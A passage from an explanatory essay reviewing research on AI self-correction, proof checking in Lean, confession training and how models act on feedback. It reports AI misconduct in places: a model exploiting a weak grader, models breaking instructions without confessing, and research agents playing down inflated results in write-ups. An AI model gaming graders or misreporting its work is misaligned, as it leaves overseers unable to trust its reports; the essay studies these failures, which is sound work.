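Some researchers reply that bad oversight is a reason to design it better. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues (2024), who argue that overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, have control over their own actions and are motivated to do the job properly. A reviewer with 15 seconds per exam answer may not meet several of these conditions, and an employer can fix that. Gaube and colleagues would add oversight beyond the individual reviewer and judge all of it by its effect on harm, which would rule out a purely ceremonial reviewer. They also list as an open question what to do when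 effective oversight is impossible.

The legal scholar Johann Laux (2024) accepts much of Green's evidence. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective, and proposes principles for institutions that treat overseers as fallible.

These replies answer the claim that human oversight can't work better than it generally does, but not the claim about legitimacy. A law that requires oversight without requiring evidence that it works still lets an organisation reassure the public without making its oversight effective. In the worked example, a supplier could truthfully say that trained staff review every high-risk output, even though 46 of the 80 errors reach the public. It could also use random samples and planted errors to estimate that number, and publish the estimate. A government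 could then use the estimate to decide whether 46 errors in 1,000 decisions was acceptable for, say, disability benefits. Green wants the government to make that decision before it buys the system.

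## Whether a model can correct itself without new information

Reviewers would have less to read if AI systems fixed their own mistakes first. The simplest way to attempt this is unaided self-correction, in which a model is prompted to check and revise its own answer without new information from test results, documents, people or other models.

A model could plausibly correct itself without new information, just as a person who adds up a column of figures a second time often finds a mistake. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. In their experiments, revision mostly made answers worse. Training has since made models much better at correcting themselves, but nearly all of that training depended on a program or an expert who could tell right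 answers from wrong ones.

### Fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones

A revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, then

$$\text{accuracy after revision} = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Suppose the fix rate is 20% and the break rate is 5%.

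| Accuracy before | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 1% | 91.25% |

Revision helps only if the model's initial accuracy, $a$, is below $f/(f+b)$, where $f$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes and $b$ is the share of right answers it makes wrong. That threshold is 80% here. Most of an accurate model's answers are already right, so revision has more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. A model that is 95% accurate and fixes 20% of its wrong answers gains only if it makes fewer than about one in a hundred of its right answers wrong.

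More rounds don't help an accurate model either. If the two rates stay the same, each round moves accuracy a quarter of the way to 80%, from above or below. The model that started at 95% falls to 91.3% and then to 88.4%.

The two rates depend on how well the model reviews its own answers. If it rewrites only the answers it flags, its fix rate is its catch rate multiplied by the chance that the rewrite is right, and its break rate is its false alarm rate multiplied by the chance that rewriting a right answer makes it wrong.

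Some early studies reported large gains because the experimenters stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so accuracy couldn't fall. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with up to two revisions.

Random guessing would have done nearly as well. A model that has ruled out one option and picks at random from the other four will find the right one within two tries half of the time, which would raise accuracy to 87.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the signal to try again, which nobody has when using a model on a real problem. Without that signal, GPT-3.5 scored 38.1% after one revision.

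### The first experiments

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made self-correction popular. In its method, one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with no extra training. The reported gain averaged about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but it depended heavily on the task. GPT-4's score on mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In a conversation test, its revised replies beat its first replies in 74.6% of comparisons.

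ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions explains the mathematics result. The feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so there was usually nothing to revise. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded five points.

The conversation task is closer to qualitative judgement, and its result looks much better, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4 both wrote and judged the replies. Madaan and colleagues report a 71% correlation between its preferences and people's on this task, so the biases of AI judges, including a preference for longer text, may have affected the result. Even by GPT-4's verdict, a system that always sent the revised reply would have sent the worse one a quarter of the time.

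On another task, the model had to write a sentence that used up to 30 given words or ideas. In the published results, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first-draft instructions were less informative than the feedback instructions. When they wrote better instructions for the first draft, it scored 81.8%, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1%. Most of the original improvement had come from the more informative instructions given at the feedback stage.

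In the main experiment, models reviewed their own answers and decided for themselves whether to change them. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
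| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The invented rates of 20% and 5% would produce accuracies of 91.6% and then 88.7%, close to GPT-4's actual decline on GSM8K. The GPT-4 and Llama 2 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. The wording of the request greatly affected the results, with Llama 2 falling to 58.0% on one prompt and 43.5% on another, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy above the first answer's.

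GPT-3.5's performance on CommonSenseQA probably fell sharply because the wrong options are all somewhat relevant to the question, so a request to look for problems pushes the model towards another option. Yao and colleagues later measured the same weakness by asking models whether they were sure.

Extra computation can still help if the model uses it to produce several answers to each problem. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the GSM8K problems with one attempt and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine independent attempts. Three copies of the model solved 83.0% by debating their answers, also with nine responses in total. Voting needs answers that a program can match and count, so it works for an arithmetic problem but not for a chart.

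*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found no fair demonstration that a model could correct itself on general tasks by prompting alone. The positive results mostly relied on answer keys or on weak instructions for the first draft. The survey did find exceptions, such as when a hard task can be broken into several easy checks. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can then ask itself where each one was born. The survey covers work up to May 2024, before developers released models that reason at length before answering.

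### Errors in a model's own text and in someone else's

Perhaps models can recognise their mistakes but don't check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message ("What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3") or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply.

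Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake, but 28% of the time when the mistake is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

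Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

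These tiny changes have large effects, but planted errors aren't the mistakes a model usually makes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The blind spot is therefore real, but removing it would fix only a small share of natural errors. Every answer in the benchmark also contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

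In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) went further and kept the false claim identical, character for character. The claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, first appeared in the model's own reasoning. The researchers then repeated it as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory, and asked the model to check the work. The most effective of these labels raised the rate at which models named and rejected the claim by up to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 87% of them when they appeared as a stored memory.

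The label doesn't explain all of the improvement, because repeating one claim also directs attention to it. In a follow-up with one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart accounted for some of the improvement and the label for the rest. Someone also has to know which claim to repeat, so the experimenter has already noticed and located the error, in the terms used earlier.

Relabelling also did not make the final answers much better. The models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the earlier mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, likewise found that several open models often recovered from errors planted in their reasoning, sometimes without acknowledging them. Recovering without mentioning the error is fine for a user who wants only the final answer, but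 it is a problem if another program has already used the wrong figure or a reviewer relies on the written working.

### Newer benchmarks and stronger models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broad comparison most favourable to self-correction. It tests eleven correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven collections and averages the scores over several models. The table shows two of these methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion without tools, neither of which gets outside help. The last column shows ordinary step-by-step reasoning without revision.

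| Test | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.6% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 75.1% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 72.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 91.7% | 67.6% | 92.0% |
| Everyday questions (CommonSenseQA) | 80.0% | 81.1% | 63.9% | 78.0% |

Self-Refine improved every score here, including two that started at 80% or more, so the general claim that unaided revision lowers accuracy is too strong. But the effect depends heavily on the method. Reflexion, which was designed to work with tools, lost almost 19 points on school mathematics without them. On the same test, a model that reasoned step by step did as well as one that revised.

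The largest gain, on GPQA, should be interpreted with caution. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The initial score was 18.6%, which suggests that the models failed to give usable answers to some questions, unless the researchers left out the options. Revision may have fixed the form of those answers as much as their content.

Tie and colleagues found that self-correction brought little benefit for DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had already trained it to verify its reasoning. The fix-and-break formula predicts a small gain for any model that starts from a high score. A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix.

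Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected three older models' wrong answers to 500 mathematics problems and asked each model to check its own.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Recognised as wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. According to Li, this is because weaker models make many arithmetic errors, which a second attempt often fixes, while a stronger model's errors come from misunderstanding the problem. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem can't be relied on to identify why its answer was wrong.

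The difference in fix rates could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek fixed five of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two results. Li also had the models revise only wrong answers, so we can't tell how often revision would have made right answers wrong, or whether it would have helped any of the models overall.

Other evidence makes the explanation more plausible. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) used GPT-4 to repair faulty chains of reasoning and fixed 78.3% of arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of wrong premises. The consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied are also hard to fix, because a model that always makes the same mistake will repeat it on another attempt. These errors did not become rarer in larger models.

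Claude 3 Haiku recognised a tenth of its errors when asked to judge its answers, but fixed almost three times as many when asked for a corrected solution. It must have solved many of the problems afresh without identifying the fault. Asking the models to locate the faulty step first made GPT-3.5 and Haiku worse at fixing their errors, probably because they often chose the wrong step. Li says this hurt all three models, but the number of errors DeepSeek fixed rose from five to eight.

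### Training a model to revise its answers

Developers can also train self-correction directly. The obvious method is to collect cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer, then train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this fails. A model trained only on corrections learns to change its answers whether or not they are wrong, but adding examples in which a right answer stays the same teaches it to change very little.

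Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards better second attempts, while a penalty keeps the model's first attempts close to what they were before training. Otherwise the model would learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The figures below are shares of all the problems in a mathematics test.

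| Training | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 points |
| Imitating successful corrections | 5.4% | 19.6% | −14.2 points |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 2.6% | 2.2% | +0.4 points |
| SCoRe | 5.8% | 1.4% | +4.4 points |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of it came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe made about a tenth as many of these changes as the untrained model, and corrected only slightly more wrong answers.

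The training needed an answer key to score both attempts, although the finished model works without one. A judgement task, such as writing a report, has no answer key. A reward model could score the two drafts instead, but the model being trained might then learn whatever edits raise the score, such as adding headings or extra detail.

Reasoning models learned to backtrack as a by-product of training that rewarded correct final answers after long written reasoning. Passages such as "Wait, that can't be right" became common, and these models catch more of their own errors. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of the false claims in its own reasoning without relabelling.

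However, *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that once a model had proposed an answer, further reflection rarely changed it and mostly repeated or justified it. Backtracking may still be useful, because a model may correct itself before it proposes an answer, but a long passage of apparent double-checking is poor evidence that the answer is right. The training again depended on checkable answers. Yin and colleagues found that practice on mathematics also improved conversation, so some of the habit of self-correction may carry over to judgement tasks, but none of these studies tested that.

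An answer key can't mark a written mathematical proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. Assessing one is therefore closer to qualitative judgement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

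The researchers therefore trained a checker first. Mathematicians gave a sample of AI-written proofs a score of 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors, and the checker earned more reward the closer it came to their scores. But it could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while criticising faults that weren't there. So the mathematicians also scored the checker's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model on those scores to judge whether each criticism was real.

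Finally, they trained the proof writer to assess its own work honestly. Its reward was

$$0.76\times\text{proof score}+0.24\times\text{accuracy of self-score}\times\text{quality of self-criticism}$$

If a proof has a fatal error, claiming it is perfect earns nothing, while describing the error well earns 0.24. For a proof with minor gaps, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. Only a sound proof that the model recognises as sound earns the full 1, so the model does best by finding and repairing faults in its draft before it submits.

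The finished model improved its proofs over several rounds of self-criticism and could pick out the better proofs from 32 attempts. With a great deal of computation, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score that year was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs.

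In the last two rounds of training, the checkers labelled new proofs without any human scores. A proof counted as correct if many independent checks found no fault that the second model confirmed. Human scores were still essential at the start, because the checkers learned from them what a fault is.

A similar programme might work for some judgement tasks. Experts could score charts or research plans, then score criticisms of them. But experts often disagree about which of two research reports is better, whereas competent readers agree on whether a proof has a gap. A checker trained on inconsistent scores would learn less, and might learn one group's taste. It would probably do best on faults that other readers can confirm once someone has described them, such as when a research plan can't distinguish between two explanations.

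Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the method that Epoch AI's agents failed to match, uses more detailed feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, start by having a model attempt a problem. They then show the same model what went wrong, such as a failed test or an error message, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its original attempt. The training signal for a token is

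$$\ln\frac{\text{probability with the feedback}}{\text{probability without it}}$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60% to 6%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely next time. In one example, a model was asked for a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$. Its answer included $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The signal was strongest on the part of the program that set the upper limit, whereas an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would have applied equally to every token.

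On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with a strong version of the usual method. With this method, the model needed a quarter as many attempts to match the usual method's final score.

The new information comes from the program that ran the code, although the method's name suggests that the model teaches itself. When the only feedback was right or wrong, Hübotter and colleagues used one of the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones, and they needed an answer key to identify the successful attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to written critiques, by training a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise write after a critique.

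Self-distillation from written critiques is more promising for judgement tasks than a method that requires an answer key, because editors and managers already write such critiques every day. But the model learns to act on whatever the critique contains, so a bad critique would teach it bad habits just as efficiently. Even good feedback doesn't guarantee the best result. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this kind of self-distillation can settle on behaviour that is strictly worse than the best available.

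### Training a model to admit its faults

A model that can't repair a fault may still be able to report it, which would tell a reviewer where to look. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

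In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were not correct. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke the model into breaking its instructions, it did so without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If it had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of those violations.

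OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. Admitting the exploit was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. The experiment was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

Almost all of the missing confessions came from cases in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore of limited use against poor judgement. Epoch's research agents had noted in their working that repeated runs would inflate their results, so a confession might have exposed what they played down in their write-ups. But a confession wouldn't reveal that a chart was too crowded if the model had judged it to be clear.

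A fluent account of an error isn't evidence of better judgement either. After the age-guessing test described earlier, Lee told each model who had written the three exam answers and asked it to explain its original choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and thanked the user in 108. In separate sessions where it was given only the exam answers, it was the least accurate model and the most confident.

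A model that is often wrong has more errors to explain, which could account for some of this. But GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and used such words in only two of its 114 explanations, so we can learn little from the explanations about how well a model judges. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 had no chance to apply what it had said. Lee did not give the model another case in the same session, which would be necessary to test whether explaining an error improves the next answer.

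### Whether checking is easier than producing

The hope that a model can correct itself rests on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but a minute to check. If the same were true of reports and research plans, a model that failed to write a good one could still recognise that its draft was bad.

A checker doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, catches 40% of its errors and wrongly rejects 10% of its right answers. It tries again until it accepts an answer. On each attempt, it produces and accepts a right answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time, so 86% of the accepted answers are right (72 out of 84). Under these conditions, any checker that rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones will improve accuracy. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps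 Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a result of this kind for problems with many steps, and it too requires only that the checker's two error rates stay within limits.

This seems to contradict the fix-and-break formula, under which the same model could easily lose accuracy. The results differ because the calculation assumes every new attempt has the same 80% chance of being right, whatever the question. But a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. If all questions were of these two kinds, trying again would change nothing, however good the checker was. Checking and retrying can remove only errors that the model makes on some attempts but not others, and these seem to be the errors that become rarer as models improve.

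Experiments have given little support to the general claim about checking. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, for models of the time, it held only where checking was exceptionally easy, as when a program or a quick glance can confirm that a sentence contains five required words. Models used reliable feedback well but had difficulty producing it themselves.

On many judgement tasks, checking well requires the same ability as doing the work well. To decide whether an experiment is the best one to run next, a reviewer has to think of the alternatives and compare what each would reveal, which is most of the work of choosing one. To notice that a report omits something important, a reviewer has to know what it should contain. In the council's road report, a model could confirm that the junction had three accidents last year. But to conclude that the school route deserved the money, it would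 have to give more weight to a ten-year rise than to a recent cluster, which it had failed to do when it wrote the report.

A model may still be able to improve its work without new information. Writers often improve their own drafts, partly because they can see the whole text when they reread it but had to write it one sentence at a time. AI judges also agree with experts on some professional documents about as often as the experts agree with each other, so models can assess such work. A model could write ten drafts and choose the one it rates highest, which should help whenever the drafts differ in ways that the model judges better than chance. It won't help if all ten drafts share a flaw, such as a crowded chart, and a model's preference for its own output could distort any comparison with someone else's work.

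Revision can also improve one quality of a draft while making another worse. Madaan and colleagues noticed this when a model revised an acronym several times. They had the model score each quality separately and choose the version with the best balance. On a judgement task, somebody has to decide what counts as a good balance, and the model that wrote the draft may have misjudged this.

A fairly simple direct test would be to have experts rate first drafts and revisions of real work without knowing which was which, and then to count how many poor drafts became acceptable and how many acceptable ones became poor. None of the experiments above did this with current models. The strongest results come from mathematics and programming, and the results on judgement tasks come mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so we don't know whether today's best models improve their judgement work when they revise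 it alone.

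## Whether tools and other models can replace the human check

A model that revises its work alone can only use its own judgement to decide whether the work was wrong. A failed test, a search result or another model's critique can give it new information. Tools can now find many errors without human involvement, and in mathematics they find almost all errors of logic. A second model catches fewer of the remaining errors than its own catch rate suggests, because models tend to miss the same errors.

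### One round of the loop

In the council's accident report, the agent's program read day-first dates as month-first. Suppose the agent also writes a test that compares the number of accidents counted with the number of rows in the file. It runs the program on 1,000 accidents, and the test fails with a message that 605 rows have no valid date, starting with 13/01/2019. The agent can tell from this date that the error is in the date format. It corrects the format and runs the test again, and the program counts all 1,000 rows.

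A revision can also pass the test without removing the error. The agent might keep reading dates month-first and swap the day and month only when that gives an impossible date. The program would then count every row, and the yearly totals would be right, but an accident on 5 March would still appear under May. Somebody would have to think of a second test to find the error.

A reliable test can make revision improve accuracy by preventing a model from changing correct answers. Without a test, a model that starts at 80% accuracy stays there if each revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its correct ones. If a test prevents it from breaking any correct answers, accuracy rises to 84% after one revision and 87.2% after two, as long as the model still fixes 20% of its wrong answers each time.

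In the benchmark by Tie and colleagues, the correction method Reflexion did badly without tools but much better with them. It scored 89.9% on school mathematics with tools and 67.6% without, and with tools it beat the models' first answers on all six tests where the researchers ran it. But Self-Refine, which uses no tools, did about as well on mathematics, and CRITIC, another tool-based method, lowered the school mathematics score by nine points. The results therefore depend as much on how a model uses outside information as on whether it has any.

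### Computer-checked mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but contributed no other mathematics.

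Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example of the loop. On the ninth day, a file failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors. An agent worked out that the library used the name Gamma for both a kind of group and a function, and decided to write the name out in full.

Lean rejects bad proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so the agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone started on a proof. On the last morning, one agent had approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a case. Missing this error would have wasted time but wouldn't have produced a false theorem, because Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof of the lemma. The agents ran on the same model, so a model can catch errors that a copy of itself has missed. We can't calculate a catch rate from such examples, because Claude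 chose most of them and nobody counted the misses.

The agents' platform had tested each proof separately, assuming that the statements each one relied on were true, so Anthropic's staff then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and joined them into a single project. They also ran the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers had written independently in a different language. A bug in Lean's kernel could have let a false proof through, but nanoda would have accepted the same proof only if it had a matching bug.

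In October, the company Axiom Math completed an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving.

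The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, so Lean is clearly better than human readers at noticing a gap in a long argument.

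A Lean check is even more valuable for a new result, which has no trusted human proof behind it. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

### What a proof checker cannot decide

A proof checker establishes that a proof supports the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's theorem as "no positive $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy the equation for every $n$ greater than 2". This sounds similar, but has a very short proof. If the equation held for both 3 and 4, then $c$ would be larger than $a$ and $b$, so

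$$a^4+b^4 < c\,a^3+c\,b^3 = c\cdot c^3 = c^4$$

which contradicts the equation for 4. Lean would accept this proof, and the real theorem would remain unproved.

Anthropic could rule out such a mistake because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that the two matched. New problems often have no such reference. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean itself. The checker then verifies every step of the proof, but a person still has to read the translation. Translating old papers is also difficult. A team led from Tsinghua University has formalised four of the theorems behind the classification, and says that staying faithful to the source is one of its main technical challenges. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026)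 reports that the team's system stops and refers doubtful passages to people.

Users also have to check which parts of Lean a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. One of Lean's text functions returned an empty string according to its definition, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof used an option that trusts Lean's compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. That option appears as an extra axiom when a user lists the proof's assumptions. A program can check this list, and Anthropic's final build fails if the proof uses any axiom beyond the standard three.

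A correct proof is also not necessarily an important one. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, called Anthropic's proof an extraordinary achievement but said it tells us nothing about mathematics. He meant that the theorem was already known.

The proof is also poor by the standards of people who maintain mathematical libraries. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. A single upgrade of Lean and its library changed 26% of the files. Lean's kernel accepts both tidy and unmaintainable proofs, so choosing between them takes qualitative judgement.

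### How well models act on correct feedback

Even a perfect check is useful only if the model can act on the result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*, using nine tasks with known answers. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini used the right answer, and sometimes a full solution, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times.

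All five models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4, improved quickly at first and then stalled. On competition mathematics, even the best finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated the same one or two wrong answers. With four options, trying each one once would have found the right answer by the fourth attempt.

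More detailed feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 73% of the competition problems when it received explanations, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But a model wrote the explanations, and some were unclear or mistaken, so it is harder to tell how much of the shortfall was due to the solver.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by having a program write the feedback. They gave 19 models tasks such as writing a text of an exact length that contained certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed everything still wrong, including how many words to add or delete, and the model could revise up to eight times. Each model attempted 480 tasks in each of three categories.

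| Model | Exact length | Required words in set places | Sentence limits and banned words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

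Better first drafts don't explain these differences. When four of the smaller models started from the same drafts on the length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time and the other three 8% to 34%. Failing models often resubmitted an earlier draft word for word. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program's instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty.

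The two leading models have practically solved this problem, so the older results shouldn't discourage their users. But the feedback in this task is about as clear as it can be. "Delete 14 words" tells the model what to fix, while "this chart is too crowded" leaves it to decide what the reader doesn't need. No comparable experiment has tested how well today's best models act on vaguer comments like that.

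### When the tool is wrong

A model that uses a tool can show automation bias, as a person can. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with notes from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. They had eleven model configurations from four vendors judge whether code was safe, using 916 pairs of functions, each with a version containing a security flaw and a repaired version. The models received no notes from the analyser, true notes, or false ones. The false notes reported either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

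True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After a false alarm, a model would look for the check reported missing and find it, but it often accepted a false assurance without looking.

The models could probably have verified the assurances too. In a pilot on short Python programs, one model made 337 claims about program structure, and none was wrong. The researchers also tried changing the instructions, but the most promising wording failed when they repeated the test on new code. They got better results by having the model verify each of the tool's claims separately and then showing it the ones that failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on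 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

This asymmetry is a problem for automated review, because a false assurance lets a flaw through, which is worse than losing a little time to a false alarm. The study covers only isolated C and C++ functions, but companies that combine models with other tools have good reason to test whether the same thing happens in their systems.

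### Two checkers that miss the same errors

If no tool can test an output, a company can ask a second model to check it, and then a third. If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2).

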